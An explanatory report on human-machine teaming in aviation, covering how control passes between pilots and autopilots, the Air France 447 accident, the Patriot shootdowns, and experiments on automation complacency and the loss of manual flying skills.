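# Human-machine teaming in aviation: moving control between pilots and automation

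## What it means for a pilot and a machine to change roles

Human-machine teaming in aviation means that people and automated systems share the work of a flight, and each can support, direct or relieve the other. Aircraft have carried automatic pilots for more than a century, and on a typical airline flight a computer moves the controls for most of the journey while the crew watches. Much of the difficulty lies in transfers of control, when control passes from a pilot to the computer, from the computer back to a pilot, or from one person to another.

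In Breaking Defense in June 2017, the defense journalist Sydney Freedberg wrote that the "holy grail" of the field is a "seamless transition between humans assisted by AI and AI overseen by humans", with both sides fully engaged. A pilot may fly while a computer checks, warns and advises, or the computer may fly while the pilot oversees it. A crew should be able to switch between these arrangements in mid-flight, with no gap in which nobody is really in charge. Freedberg was writing about the US military, whose leaders had based their strategy on combining human and machine intelligence, and most of his article concerns accidents in which the transition went wrong. He used "AI" loosely, for anything from a missile battery's firing logic to an ordinary autopilot, and most aircraft automation is of the latter kind.

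### Flying by hand and supervising

Lawrence Sperry invented the first autopilot in 1912. In *Autopilot*, Hirschman (2022) compares the original idea to cruise control in a car. The device relieved the pilot of holding a heading and an altitude for hours. The autopilot's sensors repeatedly measure what the aircraft is doing, a computer compares each measurement with the value the pilot selected, and motors move the control surfaces to reduce the difference. According to *Automated Flight Control*, a handbook chapter from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the two-axis autopilot in most light aircraft controls pitch (the nose going up and down) and roll (the wings banking). It can hold a heading and altitude by itself, or follow the navigation system along a programmed route or an approach to a runway. Airliner crews often engage the autopilot shortly after takeoff and disengage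 it on final approach.

When the nose drops, a pilot flying by hand performs that whole cycle: the pilot sees the drop, pulls back on the controls, feels the aircraft respond and eases off. With the autopilot engaged, the pilot's job becomes supervisory control. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) defines this as the system running operations automatically while a person sets goals, monitors and intervenes as needed. John Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory with more than 35 years' experience of automated air defense. He points out that the supervisor no longer deals with the system directly and works from status information that a computer passes on.

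A pilot who engages an autopilot stops flying by hand and starts monitoring. An autopilot has several modes, such as holding an altitude or climbing at a set speed, and the aircraft behaves differently in each. Flying magazine tells pilots to monitor the active modes continuously, along with the pitch trim, the setting that relieves the steady force on the controls. Pilots do this monitoring with their hands idle, and the FAA says in a design standard that people cannot stay aware of a system passively. It requires designers to give users meaningful tasks at any degree of automation, and warns that users without such tasks may respond more slowly in emergencies and lose skills.

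Researchers disagree about whether people are inherently bad at monitoring. Hawley thinks humans are very poor at supervisory control and that expecting them to supervise a complex automated system reliably is, in many respects, unreasonable. Neogi, Graydon and colleagues (2025), a team led by NASA researchers, note in *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines* that the much-cited Fitts report of 1951 called people poor *passive* monitors, which is a narrower claim. The difference matters because an inherent human weakness would be a reason to stop relying on people to monitor, whereas a weakness caused by the job designers have given them might be fixed by changing the job. Hawley's evidence comes from crews with short training and few points at which they could influence the machine, so it fits the second explanation about as well as the first.

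### What teaming adds to automation

The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) defines automation as a device that performs functions independently, without continuous input from an operator. Sperry's invention already meets that definition. Neogi and colleagues define a human–machine team as at least one person and at least one machine "working in tandem interdependently to achieve a collective goal". "Interdependently" means that each party relies on the other's work, and that the job either goes better with both than with either alone or cannot be done without both.

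They call a machine a teammate only if it can scan its surroundings, analyze them, make decisions toward its assigned goal and learn from what happens, with some freedom to act independently of its teammates. They say that current systems cannot do all of this. By their standard, much of what manufacturers sell as teaming is still a person using an elaborate tool.

Qantas Flight 32 shows a difference between automation and a human colleague. On November 4, 2010, an engine on this Airbus A380 burst after takeoff from Singapore, and the debris damaged many other systems. For more than 90 minutes the crew worked through alerts on the aircraft's electronic monitoring display, which listed what had failed and what to do about it. *Autonomous, Context-Sensitive, Task Management Systems and Decision Support Tools I* (Mosier, Fischer and colleagues, 2017) recounts that the display often directed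 the pilots to repeat actions they had already completed, even as a fuel leak put the aircraft further out of balance. The crew eventually set the action items aside, asked what still worked, built a plan from that and landed safely. The alerting logic had responded to each fault, but it could not weigh the faults together or adapt its instructions to the state of the flight. The crew would have told a human colleague to stop reading out finished checklist items.

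Teaming multiplies a problem that ordinary automation already creates. Neogi and colleagues call it an authority–responsibility mismatch, in which one agent has the authority to perform an activity while another answers for the outcome, as when an autopilot flies the cruise and the captain is responsible for the flight. The responsible party then has to monitor the acting one, which takes effort and information. Amy Pritchett's group at Pennsylvania State University simulated this with a day of drone deliveries, using five electric aircraft and 60 flights, in which one battery had degraded. According to Neogi and colleagues, no form of monitoring the group tried detected the fault perfectly, and monitoring added to the agents' workload. The study involved no human operators, so it offers little evidence about boredom or attention, but it suggests that monitoring can fail because of timing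 and missing data even when the monitor never gets bored. The group also noticed that skipping a check usually has no consequence when all is well, which makes it easy to skip the next one.

Neogi and colleagues support keeping a human pilot with figures on major incidents in which pilots averted a possible catastrophe. Equipment malfunctions were a threat in 55% of these incidents, and in over 45% of those cases no checklist or procedure existed for the malfunction, so the pilots had to work out what to do. In Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace*, Pritchett makes the related complaint that accident statistics include the technical failures that pilots could not resolve but leave out the many that they did.

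### Ten levels of automation

The best-known way of describing how people and computers divide work comes from research on remotely controlled undersea vehicles and mechanical arms. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) sets out ten levels, from a person doing everything to a computer doing everything without human approval.

At level 1 the person does the whole job up to the point of execution. At level 2 the computer offers options, at level 3 it also recommends one, and at level 4 it selects one action, which the person may accept or reject. At level 5 it carries out the action it selected if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person time to stop it first. From level 7 upward the computer does the whole job. At level 7 it always reports to the person afterward, at level 8 it reports only if asked, and at level 9 it reports only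 if its own criteria require it. At level 10 it also uses its own criteria to determine whether to do the job at all.

A pilot flying by hand on basic instruments is at level 1. A flight director is in the middle of the scale, at level 4. It computes the pitch and roll needed to follow a chosen path and shows them as commands on the pilot's display, which the pilot may follow or ignore. Automatic ground-collision avoidance, used on some fighters, is higher, at roughly level 7. When the aircraft is about to hit terrain, the system pulls it up without waiting for approval.

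The flight director also shows how small the step from one level to another can be. In the aircraft described in the US Army manual *TM 1-1510-218-10*, the pilot maneuvers to satisfy the flight director's commands, "as does the autopilot when it is engaged". The flight director computes the commands the same way in both cases, but engaging the autopilot changes the pilot's whole task because the autopilot now follows them instead.

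The scale applies to single decisions rather than whole aircraft, since an airliner may be holding its altitude at a high level of automation while the choice to divert to another airport remains at level 1. Critics also object that a single scale makes every gain in machine control look like a loss of human control. Accidents happen during moves from one level to another, and the scale does not describe how those moves are made.

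### Two opposite failures

In one kind of failure, the automation returns control to a pilot who is not ready for it, as the autopilot did on Air France 447 in 2009. Crews do not always choose when this happens. SKYbrary's *Uncommanded Autopilot Disconnect* (2025) lists causes including an accidental button press, an unintended movement of the manual trim and a malfunction in a fly-by-wire system, in which the flight controls work by electronic signals through a computer. Some handovers are designed into the system. Igor Cherepinsky, then director of autonomy programs at the helicopter maker Sikorsky, told Breaking Defense that "when we don't know how to do something, we just hand the control back". He added that the person receiving it might have no chance of success.

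Automation that hands back control at the limit of its competence leaves people with the hardest situations. Paul Scharre, a specialist in military autonomy at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, calls automation "brittle" in Breaking Defense's *Artificial Stupidity*, the first article in Freedberg's series. Automation may outperform any human in the conditions its programmers foresaw, but it can fail in an instant outside them. Because the system handles the routine work, the person who takes over has had no recent practice.

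In the opposite failure, the machine carries on wrongly without warning, and the person assumes that all is well. Scharre calls this "the illusion of human judgment" in the 2017 handoff article. He was discussing a driver who died in 2016 when a Tesla on Autopilot failed to brake for a truck. The driver had earlier posted a video of the same system apparently saving him from a collision, so his trust had some basis. Scharre argued that the belief that somebody is in the loop can itself cause complacency, even though an inattentive person supplies no judgment.

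Hawley's "dangerous middle ground", the region between manual control and full, reliable automation, explains why the illusion persists. Machines in this region still need people to intervene at critical points, but they work well enough for long enough that the people watching them lose the alertness and familiarity that intervention requires. His main example is the Patriot air-defense system, which in automatic mode fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in this mode classified a British Tornado as a radar-seeking missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. The Army then put the launchers on standby but left the system in automatic. When a false missile track appeared, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them, and the system fired, killing the pilot of a US Navy F-18.

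The second shootdown is more troubling because the Army had deliberately placed a human decision between the computer and the launch, and the officer made that decision without realizing what it would do. Hawley concludes that automation in the hands of a badly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system", whatever the policy documents require. He has a stake in this conclusion, since he warned the Army against this use of Patriot in an unpublished 1992 paper. But he also reports similar incidents in later tests of upgraded software, when events departed from the script, and these are hard to blame on one officer's mistakes. War Room (2026), a US Army War College publication, still raises this worry, predicting that people inside machine-speed decision systems will at best maintain an illusion of control.

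The same dilemma applies in the cockpit, although the missile battery's crew had far less time than most pilots get. If designers make automation disengage at the first doubtful reading, pilots will face more sudden handovers, but if they make it persist, more errors will continue unnoticed. Adjusting the threshold for disengaging only trades one failure for the other unless the transfer itself improves.

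### What a transfer has to achieve

This report compares the cases that follow using five conditions. Cockpit custom and regulation already cover parts of this list, but it is not a published standard. The main US rule for airliner autopilots is *Flight guidance system*, in the electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR).

1. Both parties know who has authority, the power to decide what the aircraft does and to overrule the other. Human pilots settle this aloud. In the FAA procedure that Flying prints, the instructor says "You have the flight controls", the student answers "I have the flight controls", and the instructor repeats the first sentence. AOPA's *You have the flight controls*, from the US pilots' association, adds that both must also know who is *not* flying. For automation, the federal rule requires a visual and audible warning to each pilot after the autopilot disengages, and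 a display of the current mode. The position of a selector switch does not count as such a display. A switch shows what somebody asked for, which may differ from what the system is doing.

2. The receiver understands the situation. This covers the aircraft, the surroundings and what the other party was trying to do. The rule asks designers to minimize confusion about the autopilot's behavior, but a pilot can read the mode correctly and still not know why the autopilot has just let go.

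3. There is time to act. Neogi and colleagues caution against counting on a pilot to deal with a fault if the pilot would lack the time, the awareness or the skill. They give the case of an electric aircraft with eight rotors whose innermost control system fails: it is unclear what a pilot could do at all.

4. The controls match the aircraft's state. An autopilot may be holding a steady force against a badly trimmed aircraft, and when it lets go the nose can lurch. Under normal conditions the federal rule permits only a "minor transient" at disengagement, a disturbance well within the crew's capabilities. In rare or abnormal conditions it tolerates a larger one, provided that recovery does not call for exceptional skill, alertness or strength.

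5. Either side can decline the task or take it back. The rule gives pilots a quick-disconnect control on each control wheel, and it forbids an autopilot that creates a hazard when the crew overpowers it. Declining is another matter. Between two people, the exchange is incomplete until the receiver has spoken. The rule requires its warning *following* disengagement, with no step at which the pilot accepts, so a pilot who is not ready has the aircraft anyway. Cherepinsky's proposed remedy was a computer co-pilot that stays on throughout the flight and returns tasks only when the person can take them.

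## Air France 447: an autopilot hands over to an unready crew

Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 carrying 228 people, left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of May 31, 2009. Early the next morning, over the Atlantic, the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds later, killing everyone aboard. Both engines were working normally, and the fault that caused the disconnection cleared in about a minute.

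Searchers raised the flight recorders from a depth of 3,900 meters almost two years after the crash. The fullest account of their data is the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's air accident investigation authority.

### From disconnection to impact

The captain left the cockpit to rest at 2:02 UTC, as the aircraft neared a band of tropical storms. The copilot in the right seat, who was 32 and had 2,936 flying hours, was flying. He had said several times that he wanted to climb out of the cloud, but the air was too warm for the aircraft to go much higher. The copilot in the left seat was 37 and had more than twice as many hours. At about 2:08 he suggested going left, and the crew turned 12 degrees and slowed slightly.

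| Time (UTC) | Seconds after disconnection | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | 0 | With ice crystals probably blocking the airspeed probes, the autopilot disconnects and the flight controls drop to a mode with less protection. The right-seat copilot says "I have the controls" and pulls the nose up. |
| 2:10:10 | 5 | The stall warning sounds briefly, then again three seconds later. |
| 2:10:16 | 11 | The left-seat copilot says "we've lost the speeds". |
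| 2:10:36 | 31 | The left-hand speed display becomes valid again. The aircraft has lost about 50 knots. |
| 2:10:51 | 46 | The stall warning starts to sound continuously. The right-seat copilot applies full thrust and keeps pulling back. |
| About 2:11:06 | 61 | All three speed displays agree, at 185 knots. The aircraft is near its peak of about 38,000 feet. |
| 2:11:42 | 97 | The captain returns. |
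| 2:11:45 | 100 | The stall warning stops. The aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet per minute. |
| About 2:12:17 | 132 | The right-seat copilot pushes the nose down, and the stall warning returns. |
| About 2:13:47 | 222 | Both copilots move their sticks at the same time. |
| 2:14:28 | 263 | The aircraft hits the sea. |

The right-seat copilot raised the nose from its cruise position, about 2.5 degrees above the horizon, to 11 degrees within ten seconds, and the aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute. An airliner at that height can climb so fast only by losing speed. The left-seat copilot noticed the climb and asked him several times to descend. The right-seat copilot lowered the nose somewhat, but the aircraft kept climbing.

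A wing stalls and loses lift when its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the air, is too steep. To recover, the pilot has to lower the nose. The right-seat copilot mostly held it up, and by about 2:12 the angle of attack was around 40 degrees. The BEA judged that by then only a very purposeful crew that understood the situation might have saved the aircraft.

### What the computers had detected

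The A330 has three airspeed probes, which are forward-facing tubes that measure the pressure of the oncoming air. A computer calculates the speed by comparing this pressure with the still-air pressure from another sensor. In some high-altitude clouds, ice crystals enter a tube faster than its heater can melt them, and the measured speed drops sharply, usually for a minute or two.

The flight control computers compare the three speeds and also check for a fall of more than 30 knots within one second. Airbus had designed this second check to detect the icing of several probes at once, and it worked. The cockpit's monitoring display then showed the consequences, including that the autopilot and automatic thrust were off and that the flight controls had lost protections, but it had no message that the airspeeds were unreliable. One message gave a maximum speed without a minimum, which the BEA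 thought could make a crew fear flying too fast.

Other instruments were misleading too. The A330 uses its measured speed to correct its altitude reading, so when the measured speed dropped sharply, the displayed altitude fell by about 300 feet. The right-seat copilot may have pulled up to correct a descent that was not happening.

The flight director's command bars caused a longer-lasting problem. A crew has to press a button to re-engage the autopilot, but the bars came back by themselves whenever the computers had two speeds they treated as valid. At 2:10:26 they reappeared with a target climb of 6,000 feet per minute, close to the aircraft's actual rate of climb. Later the target was 1,400 feet per minute, and the bars still indicated nose-up while the stall warning sounded. The BEA thought the right-seat copilot had probably tried to follow them. The crew never switched the flight directors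 off, although the procedure for unreliable airspeed requires it.

### Protection that did not come from the autopilot

The A330 is fly-by-wire, so when a pilot moves the stick, flight control computers work out how far to move each control surface. In their usual mode, which Airbus calls normal law, these computers also keep the aircraft within limits of pitch, bank, speed and angle of attack. This flight-envelope protection applies when a pilot is flying by hand, so the aircraft will not stall even if the pilot holds the stick fully back. In Breaking Defense, Freedberg mistakenly credits the autopilot with this protection. He writes that in the normal flight mode "the autopilot would have overridden any dangerous inputs", while in the emergency mode it let the crew do anything.

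The autopilot and the stall protection run on separate computers, but both depend on the airspeed probes, so one fault removed both within about a second. The flight controls switched to a version of "alternate law", in which a warning replaces the limit on angle of attack. If only the autopilot had disconnected, the same pull on the stick would not have stalled the aircraft.

Alternate law also took away a clue that a stall is approaching. In most conventional aircraft, the pilot has to pull harder and harder to keep the nose up as the aircraft slows. In alternate law, an A330 with too little thrust can slow until it stalls without anyone touching the stick. The system also adjusted the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to match the copilot's nose-up inputs. The stabilizer moved from 3 to 13 degrees nose-up in about a minute and stayed there until impact.

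The left-seat copilot read out the change to alternate law. The BEA was unsure whether his colleague understood what this meant, and said the colleague might have shared a common belief that the aircraft could not stall.

### The stall warning and the sticks

The threshold for the stall warning depends on the aircraft's speed relative to the speed of sound. In cruise the margin is only about 1.5 degrees of angle of attack. The two brief warnings just after the disconnection were genuine and should have lasted longer. They stopped because the iced probes gave such low speed readings that the computer raised the threshold to about 10 degrees.

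The stall warning later went silent for a different reason. If all three measured speeds are below 60 knots, the software disables the warning to prevent false alarms, because the angle-of-attack sensors need enough airflow to be reliable. Flight 447 was falling so steeply, with its nose up, that the probes measured very low speeds even after the ice had cleared. When the right-seat copilot lowered the nose, the speeds became valid and the warning came back. Lowering the nose was correct, but a pilot could easily have concluded from the alarm that it was making things worse.

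This explains some of the later confusion, including the captain's, since he returned just before the stall warning first went silent. It cannot explain how the aircraft came to stall, because by then the warning had sounded continuously for 54 seconds without either copilot mentioning it. The BEA suggested that they might not have registered it, partly because an altitude alert had sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before it began. They might also have heard the warning but not believed it, as crews in earlier incidents had done.

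The left-seat copilot had little chance of seeing that his colleague was still pulling back. Each pilot on an A330 has a small stick on the outer side of the seat, and moving one stick does not move the other. It was also night and they were in cloud, so he could not see a horizon outside to judge how high the nose was. At 2:11:37 he said "controls to the left" and took priority, which makes one stick override the other. The right-seat copilot took priority back almost at once without saying so.

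### Why this crew lost control

In the minutes before the autopilot disconnected, the copilots adjusted the weather radar, changed course, reduced speed and warned the cabin crew of turbulence. The BEA heard no sign of drowsiness on the voice recording, and the right-seat copilot took the controls immediately. Scharre, who took the crash as a lesson about vigilance, told Breaking Defense that it makes no sense to leave people idle for almost the whole flight and count on them to take over in an instant. That may be true in general, but it fits this crew poorly. Long hours of automatic flight had left the crew short of practice at flying by hand. Airline pilots hardly ever do so at cruising altitude, and the two copilots had never trained for it.

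Startle, the involuntary reaction to a sudden event, better explains the first pull on the stick. Pilots had reacted similarly in another A330, flown by the Brazilian airline TAM in November 2003. After ice blocked at least two probes and the autopilot disconnected, both pilots pulled back, one of them as far as the stick would go. When the stall warning sounded, they pushed forward hard, and their altitude varied by less than 600 feet. The BEA found it fairly easy to understand why the copilot on Flight 447 first pulled back, but not why he kept doing so. Its possible explanations include his being overloaded by the alarms, his focus on keeping the wings level, and his earlier wish to climb.

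Both copilots had practiced an unreliable-airspeed exercise in a simulator within the previous six months, but it was unlike the event. In Air France's version, the aircraft was at low altitude, all three speeds went wrong in a similar way, and no failure messages appeared. Pilots told the investigators that the exercise involved little or no surprise. On the night of the accident, the unreliable airspeed came with a stream of messages, and the crew did not connect it with the exercise. Their stall practice had also been at low altitude, with a warning they expected.

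The best evidence for weighing these explanations comes from 13 earlier cases of unreliable airspeed in cruise on A330s and the related A340. The autopilot disconnected in all of them, and the stall warning sounded in nine. Apart from some deliberate descents, the crews kept their altitude within about a thousand feet. So poor displays and ill-matched training did not make a crash inevitable, and Flight 447 differed in the sustained pull on the stick. But the BEA found no sign that any of the 13 crews had followed the official procedure meant to protect them. Thirteen cases, chosen because enough data survived, cannot show how often a crew would react as Flight 447's did, and that rate needs to be very close to zero for an airline that flies the route every night.

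### A simple procedure that nobody used

The crew's position was far from hopeless at the start. Airbus had a procedure for this situation, so Cherepinsky's complaint, that designers hand back control when they do not know what else to do, does not fit this case. The procedure has the crew switch off the automatic systems, set the nose at about 5 degrees with climb thrust, and then look up more exact values in a table. None of this requires an airspeed reading. Even doing nothing would have been much better than what happened. In the BEA's simulation of the first 50 seconds with no pilot input, the aircraft slowly rolled left while its pitch and altitude changed little.

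But a crew has to recognize the problem before it can use the procedure. Air France's manual called for the immediate actions only if the fault dangerously affected the flight, and pilots tended to associate that condition with being close to the ground. Airbus also relied on the crew's response in its safety analysis. It classed a sudden loss of several airspeed readings as "major", below "critical" and "catastrophic", on the grounds that crews were trained in the procedure. The responses of the 13 earlier crews suggest that this was too optimistic.

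The simplicity of the procedure is also an argument against handing control to the crew. If the right response was to hold a fixed pitch and thrust for a minute or two, a computer could in principle have done it, because the aircraft measures its pitch with inertial sensors that do not use the airspeed probes. But designers had good reason to stop an ordinary autopilot from flying on with unreliable airspeed readings. In 1996 a blocked probe on a Birgenair Boeing 757 made the captain's speed reading far too high. The autopilot raised the nose and the automatic throttle reduced power, and the aircraft lost speed and crashed into the sea. An autopilot that ignored airspeed and held only pitch and thrust would have avoided that error and given the crew of Flight 447 time to work out what had failed.

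### New probes, new training and a criminal conviction

Airbus and the regulators knew about the icing before the crash. Between February 2005 and March 2009, ten airlines reported 16 incidents in which water or ice might have blocked at least two probes on an A330 or A340, nine of them in 2008. That year, Air Caraïbes decided to fit a newer probe model to all its A330s and asked the French authorities for their position. On March 30, 2009, the European regulator, EASA, wrote that the situation did not justify making the change mandatory. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, Airbus and Air France began modifying aircraft, including the probes, on May 30, two days before the crash. In August, EASA ordered airlines to replace the older model.

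The BEA made 41 safety recommendations on subjects including pilot training, simulators, cockpit design and how a captain hands over before a rest. In 2009, the stall procedure was to lower the angle of attack and apply full thrust at the same time, and pilots expected to lose very little height. Manufacturers have since changed the procedure so that pilots lower the angle of attack first, even if the aircraft loses height. European rules now require airline pilots to train in preventing and recovering from a loss of control.

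French courts have disagreed about whether Airbus and Air France caused the deaths. In April 2023 a lower court acquitted both companies of involuntary manslaughter. The court found some errors of "imprudence" but "no indisputable link of causality" with the accident, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). The Paris appeals court reversed this on May 21, 2026. It held the two companies "solely and entirely responsible" and fined each the maximum of €225,000, AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026) reports. Both said they would appeal, Newsday (2026) reported. The word "solely" is hard to reconcile with the BEA's list of causes, which includes the pilots' control inputs, though the BEA, unlike a court, does not assign blame.

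### The handover against the five conditions

The transfer from autopilot to pilot was clear, since an alarm sounded, the right-seat copilot said he had the controls, and his colleague acknowledged it. It was less clear which of the two copilots was in charge. The captain had implied that the right-seat copilot was his deputy but had not said so in front of both, and the other, more experienced copilot gradually took the lead. Near the end both were moving their sticks, until the right-seat copilot said "go ahead you have the controls".

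Neither copilot understood why the autopilot had disconnected, and the captain faced the same problem when he returned to the cockpit. The aircraft was falling fast, and the copilots told him they had lost control and had "tried everything". He needed to ask what had happened and in what order, but the situation was too urgent.

The crew had 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning, which was enough time to set a safe pitch and thrust but not to diagnose the fault from a changing list of messages. The left-seat copilot began that diagnosis before the aircraft was on a steady path.

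**Matching controls.** The autopilot disconnected just as a gust hit, and the aircraft rolled 8.4 degrees in two seconds. In alternate law the stick also worked differently in roll, though not in pitch, and the right-seat copilot's first corrections moved it almost from one limit to the other. The engines were at 84% of their rated fan speed, but level flight needed 95%. This was because the automatic thrust had been slowing the aircraft when it disconnected, and the engines stayed locked at its last setting.

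**Declining or giving back the task.** The crew could not refuse control of the aircraft. They could have tried to re-engage the autopilot once the computers had two speeds that agreed, and seven of the 13 earlier crews did this during their own incidents. In two of those seven cases, the two speeds agreed but were both wrong.

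## Experiments on people who watch automation

Experiments are better evidence than the Flight 447 accident on whether people can keep watching a machine that does nearly all the work, because a researcher can make the automation fail on a schedule and count how many failures people notice. The accident is poor evidence on this question because the crew seemed alert when the autopilot disconnected.

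People may miss a failure because their vigilance has declined, meaning they have become worse at noticing rare signals during a long watch. They may also be complacent, meaning they check the automation less than its possible failures warrant, usually after it has worked well for a long time. Either can lead to the out-of-the-loop problem, a loss of awareness and skill that makes a person take over slowly or incorrectly. The cause matters to designers because a rest break may restore vigilance but does little for someone who has decided the automation doesn't need checking.

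### A monitor that missed some faults

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. Forty people flew a simple flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They did a tracking task by hand and managed the fuel, while an automated routine watched for system malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the participants were supposed to catch. The routine's reliability, the share of malfunctions it detected, stayed high or stayed low for some participants and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others.

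After about 20 minutes, people whose automated routine had constant reliability detected substantially fewer of its failures than people whose routine varied in reliability. The constant group included people whose routine performed poorly throughout, which suggests that constant reliability discouraged people from checking, whether or not the automation was any good. Someone with three tasks has a reason to neglect one that a machine does well, but not one in which the machine keeps missing faults.

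Parasuraman and colleagues also tested people whose only task was monitoring. These people detected failures very efficiently, whether the routine's reliability stayed constant or changed. Tiredness and boredom therefore cannot be the main explanation for the poor results among people who had other tasks, since those who only monitored should have been more bored. The people with other tasks were probably looking at those tasks instead of the automation.

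In a later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey report complacency in experts as well as novices and conclude that simple practice cannot overcome it. They also discuss automation bias, in which people follow a decision aid's wrong advice or fail to act because the aid has not told them to. Training and instructions do not prevent this bias, and it affects teams as well as individuals, so a second pilot does not necessarily protect against it.

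### Taking over from an expert system

A person who notices a failure still has to take over the work. Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied this step in *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation*. Student participants did a navigation task with an expert system, a program that makes or recommends decisions using rules drawn from human expertise. The researchers then made the system fail and measured how quickly the students decided what to do without it.

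Low situation awareness, a poor grasp of what was happening and what it implied, was associated with slower decisions after the failure. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of low awareness was a shift from active to passive processing. A person choosing a route must work out why one is better than another, whereas a person watching a computer choose can read the answer without working that out. The amount of awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they kept.

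This result supports the FAA's rule about giving users meaningful tasks. It may also help explain why supervision is hard even for diligent people, since a supervisor can look at every display and still understand less than the person who made the decisions. The participants eventually reached their decisions, and the measured harm was a delay. But a cockpit crew may have less than a minute to act, so a delay can cause an accident.

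### Where pilots' thoughts go

Manufacturers have long argued that automation frees pilots from tedious control tasks so that they can think ahead. Casner and Schooler (2014), in *Thoughts in Flight*, questioned pilots to find out whether they use the time that way. Eighteen Boeing 747-400 pilots, averaging about 11,000 flying hours, flew an arrival into New York's Kennedy airport in a full simulator at NASA. They had to cross two points on the route at set altitudes, and the second also at a set speed.

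The pilots could choose between two levels of automation. At the higher level, the flight management computer worked out when to start descending and controlled the descent. At the lower level, the pilot estimated when to start and dialed in each altitude and speed, but the computer still steered the aircraft along the route. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked what kind of thing the pilot was thinking about, collecting 144 answers in all.

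| Automation in use | Task at hand | Flight more generally | Unrelated to the flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower level (24 answers) | 50% | 29% | 21% |
| Higher level (120 answers) | 27% | 56% | 18% |

The results support the manufacturers' argument fairly well. With more automation, pilots thought less about the immediate task and more about the rest of the flight, and their minds wandered about as often as before. Their minds wandered more when the flight was going well. Unrelated thoughts made up 21% of answers when pilots were on the way to meeting the next altitude or speed requirement, but only 7% when they were about to miss it. The share was highest, at 25%, when pilots had their hands off the automation's controls.

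Pilots seem to bring their attention back when they see trouble. This works when they can see a problem developing, but a silent failure gives them no cue. The comparison between the two levels is less reliable because pilots chose the level themselves and used the lower one for only a sixth of the answers.

Casner and Schooler later studied pilots whose job was to monitor. According to UC Santa Barbara, where Schooler works, other duties such as talking to air traffic control kept the pilots from tiring but also made them miss events. When nobody interrupted them, they reported thinking about unrelated things up to 50% of the time, and this often made them miss events too.

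This is hard to reconcile with the 1993 experiment, in which people who only had to monitor did very well. The most likely reason is that those participants had to find frequent malfunctions in a half-hour session, while a pilot on a normal flight goes long stretches with nothing going wrong. Drone supervisors often complain of boredom for the same reason. If this explanation is right, pilots need enough other work to stay engaged, but not so much that it competes with monitoring. Nobody has shown how much that is for an airline crew.

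### Skills that last and skills that fade

Pilots who do keep watching may still be out of practice. In 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained people to fly on instruments, then tested them again after four months without flying. Their ability to scan the instruments and move the controls held up surprisingly well, but their memory for procedures and their ability to keep track of the flight deteriorated significantly. Airline pilots differ from these trainees because they fly constantly but let computers do much of the work.

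In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots from US airlines, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours. Each flew in the NASA simulator with the autopilot, then by hand with the flight director's commands, and then by hand without them. A working 747 pilot sat in the other seat and carried out routine requests, but did not give advice or point out problems.

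Only two of the 16 pilots said they ever practiced with both the autopilot and the flight director off. The group still flew reasonably well. On the arrival, they strayed from the assigned course once in 96 hand-flown course assignments. They missed the assigned speed by more than 10 knots in 4 of 48 cases with the autopilot, 11 of 48 by hand with the flight director, and 7 of 48 by hand without it. These differences were not statistically significant. Casner and colleagues suspected that some pilots misunderstood how the automatic throttle behaves when the autopilot is off. Pilots had more trouble with speed on the missed approach, the busy climb after an abandoned landing. They missed 12 of 32 speed assignments there in one of the two hand-flown conditions and 2 of 32 in the other.

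Navigation was much worse. The researchers took away the flight management computer and had the pilots navigate by radio beacons on the ground, a skill they had all learned in training but no longer practiced. Nearly all could tune a beacon and fly to it. But four failed to start a descent to an altitude they had just read aloud from the chart, three went below the minimum altitude on the approach, and six did not fly the published heading after abandoning the landing. Only one pilot finished the exercise without a scored error. Since the pilots could operate the equipment, the researchers thought most of these errors happened because the pilots didn't keep checking the chart and working out what came next.

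The pilots also faced three instrument faults. The researchers had secretly disabled the warnings that would normally identify such faults.

| Fault | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed the problem | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagging | 100% | 69% | 81% | 75% strayed from the assigned altitude |
| Heading indicator wrong | 94% | 63% | 56% | 38% strayed from the assigned heading |
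| All airspeeds wrong | 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% triggered the stall warning |

The last fault resembles the one on Flight 447. Fifteen of the 16 pilots followed the false airspeed until the stick shaker went off, vibrating the control column to warn of a stall. Half of the pilots had the problem under control after at most two warnings, but the others had between 4 and 13. So very experienced pilots can recognize unreliable airspeed and still struggle to handle it. But 14 correctly lowered the nose at the first warning, which makes the sustained pull on Flight 447's stick look more unusual. Seven pilots said their airline had them practice puzzling instrument readings at least sometimes, but they did no better than the rest. Casner and colleagues thought such practice might cover only a few familiar failures, as Air France's unreliable-airspeed exercise did.

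Pilots whose minds wandered more during the session did worse on the thinking tasks. The share of unrelated thoughts correlated with the number of navigation errors (0.56) and the number of stall warnings (0.76), where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who habitually let their minds drift while the automation flies get less practice at following the flight, and so lose the skill. The data also fit a simpler explanation, that some pilots are less attentive in general. Because the study had only 16 pilots, the true correlation with navigation errors could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8.

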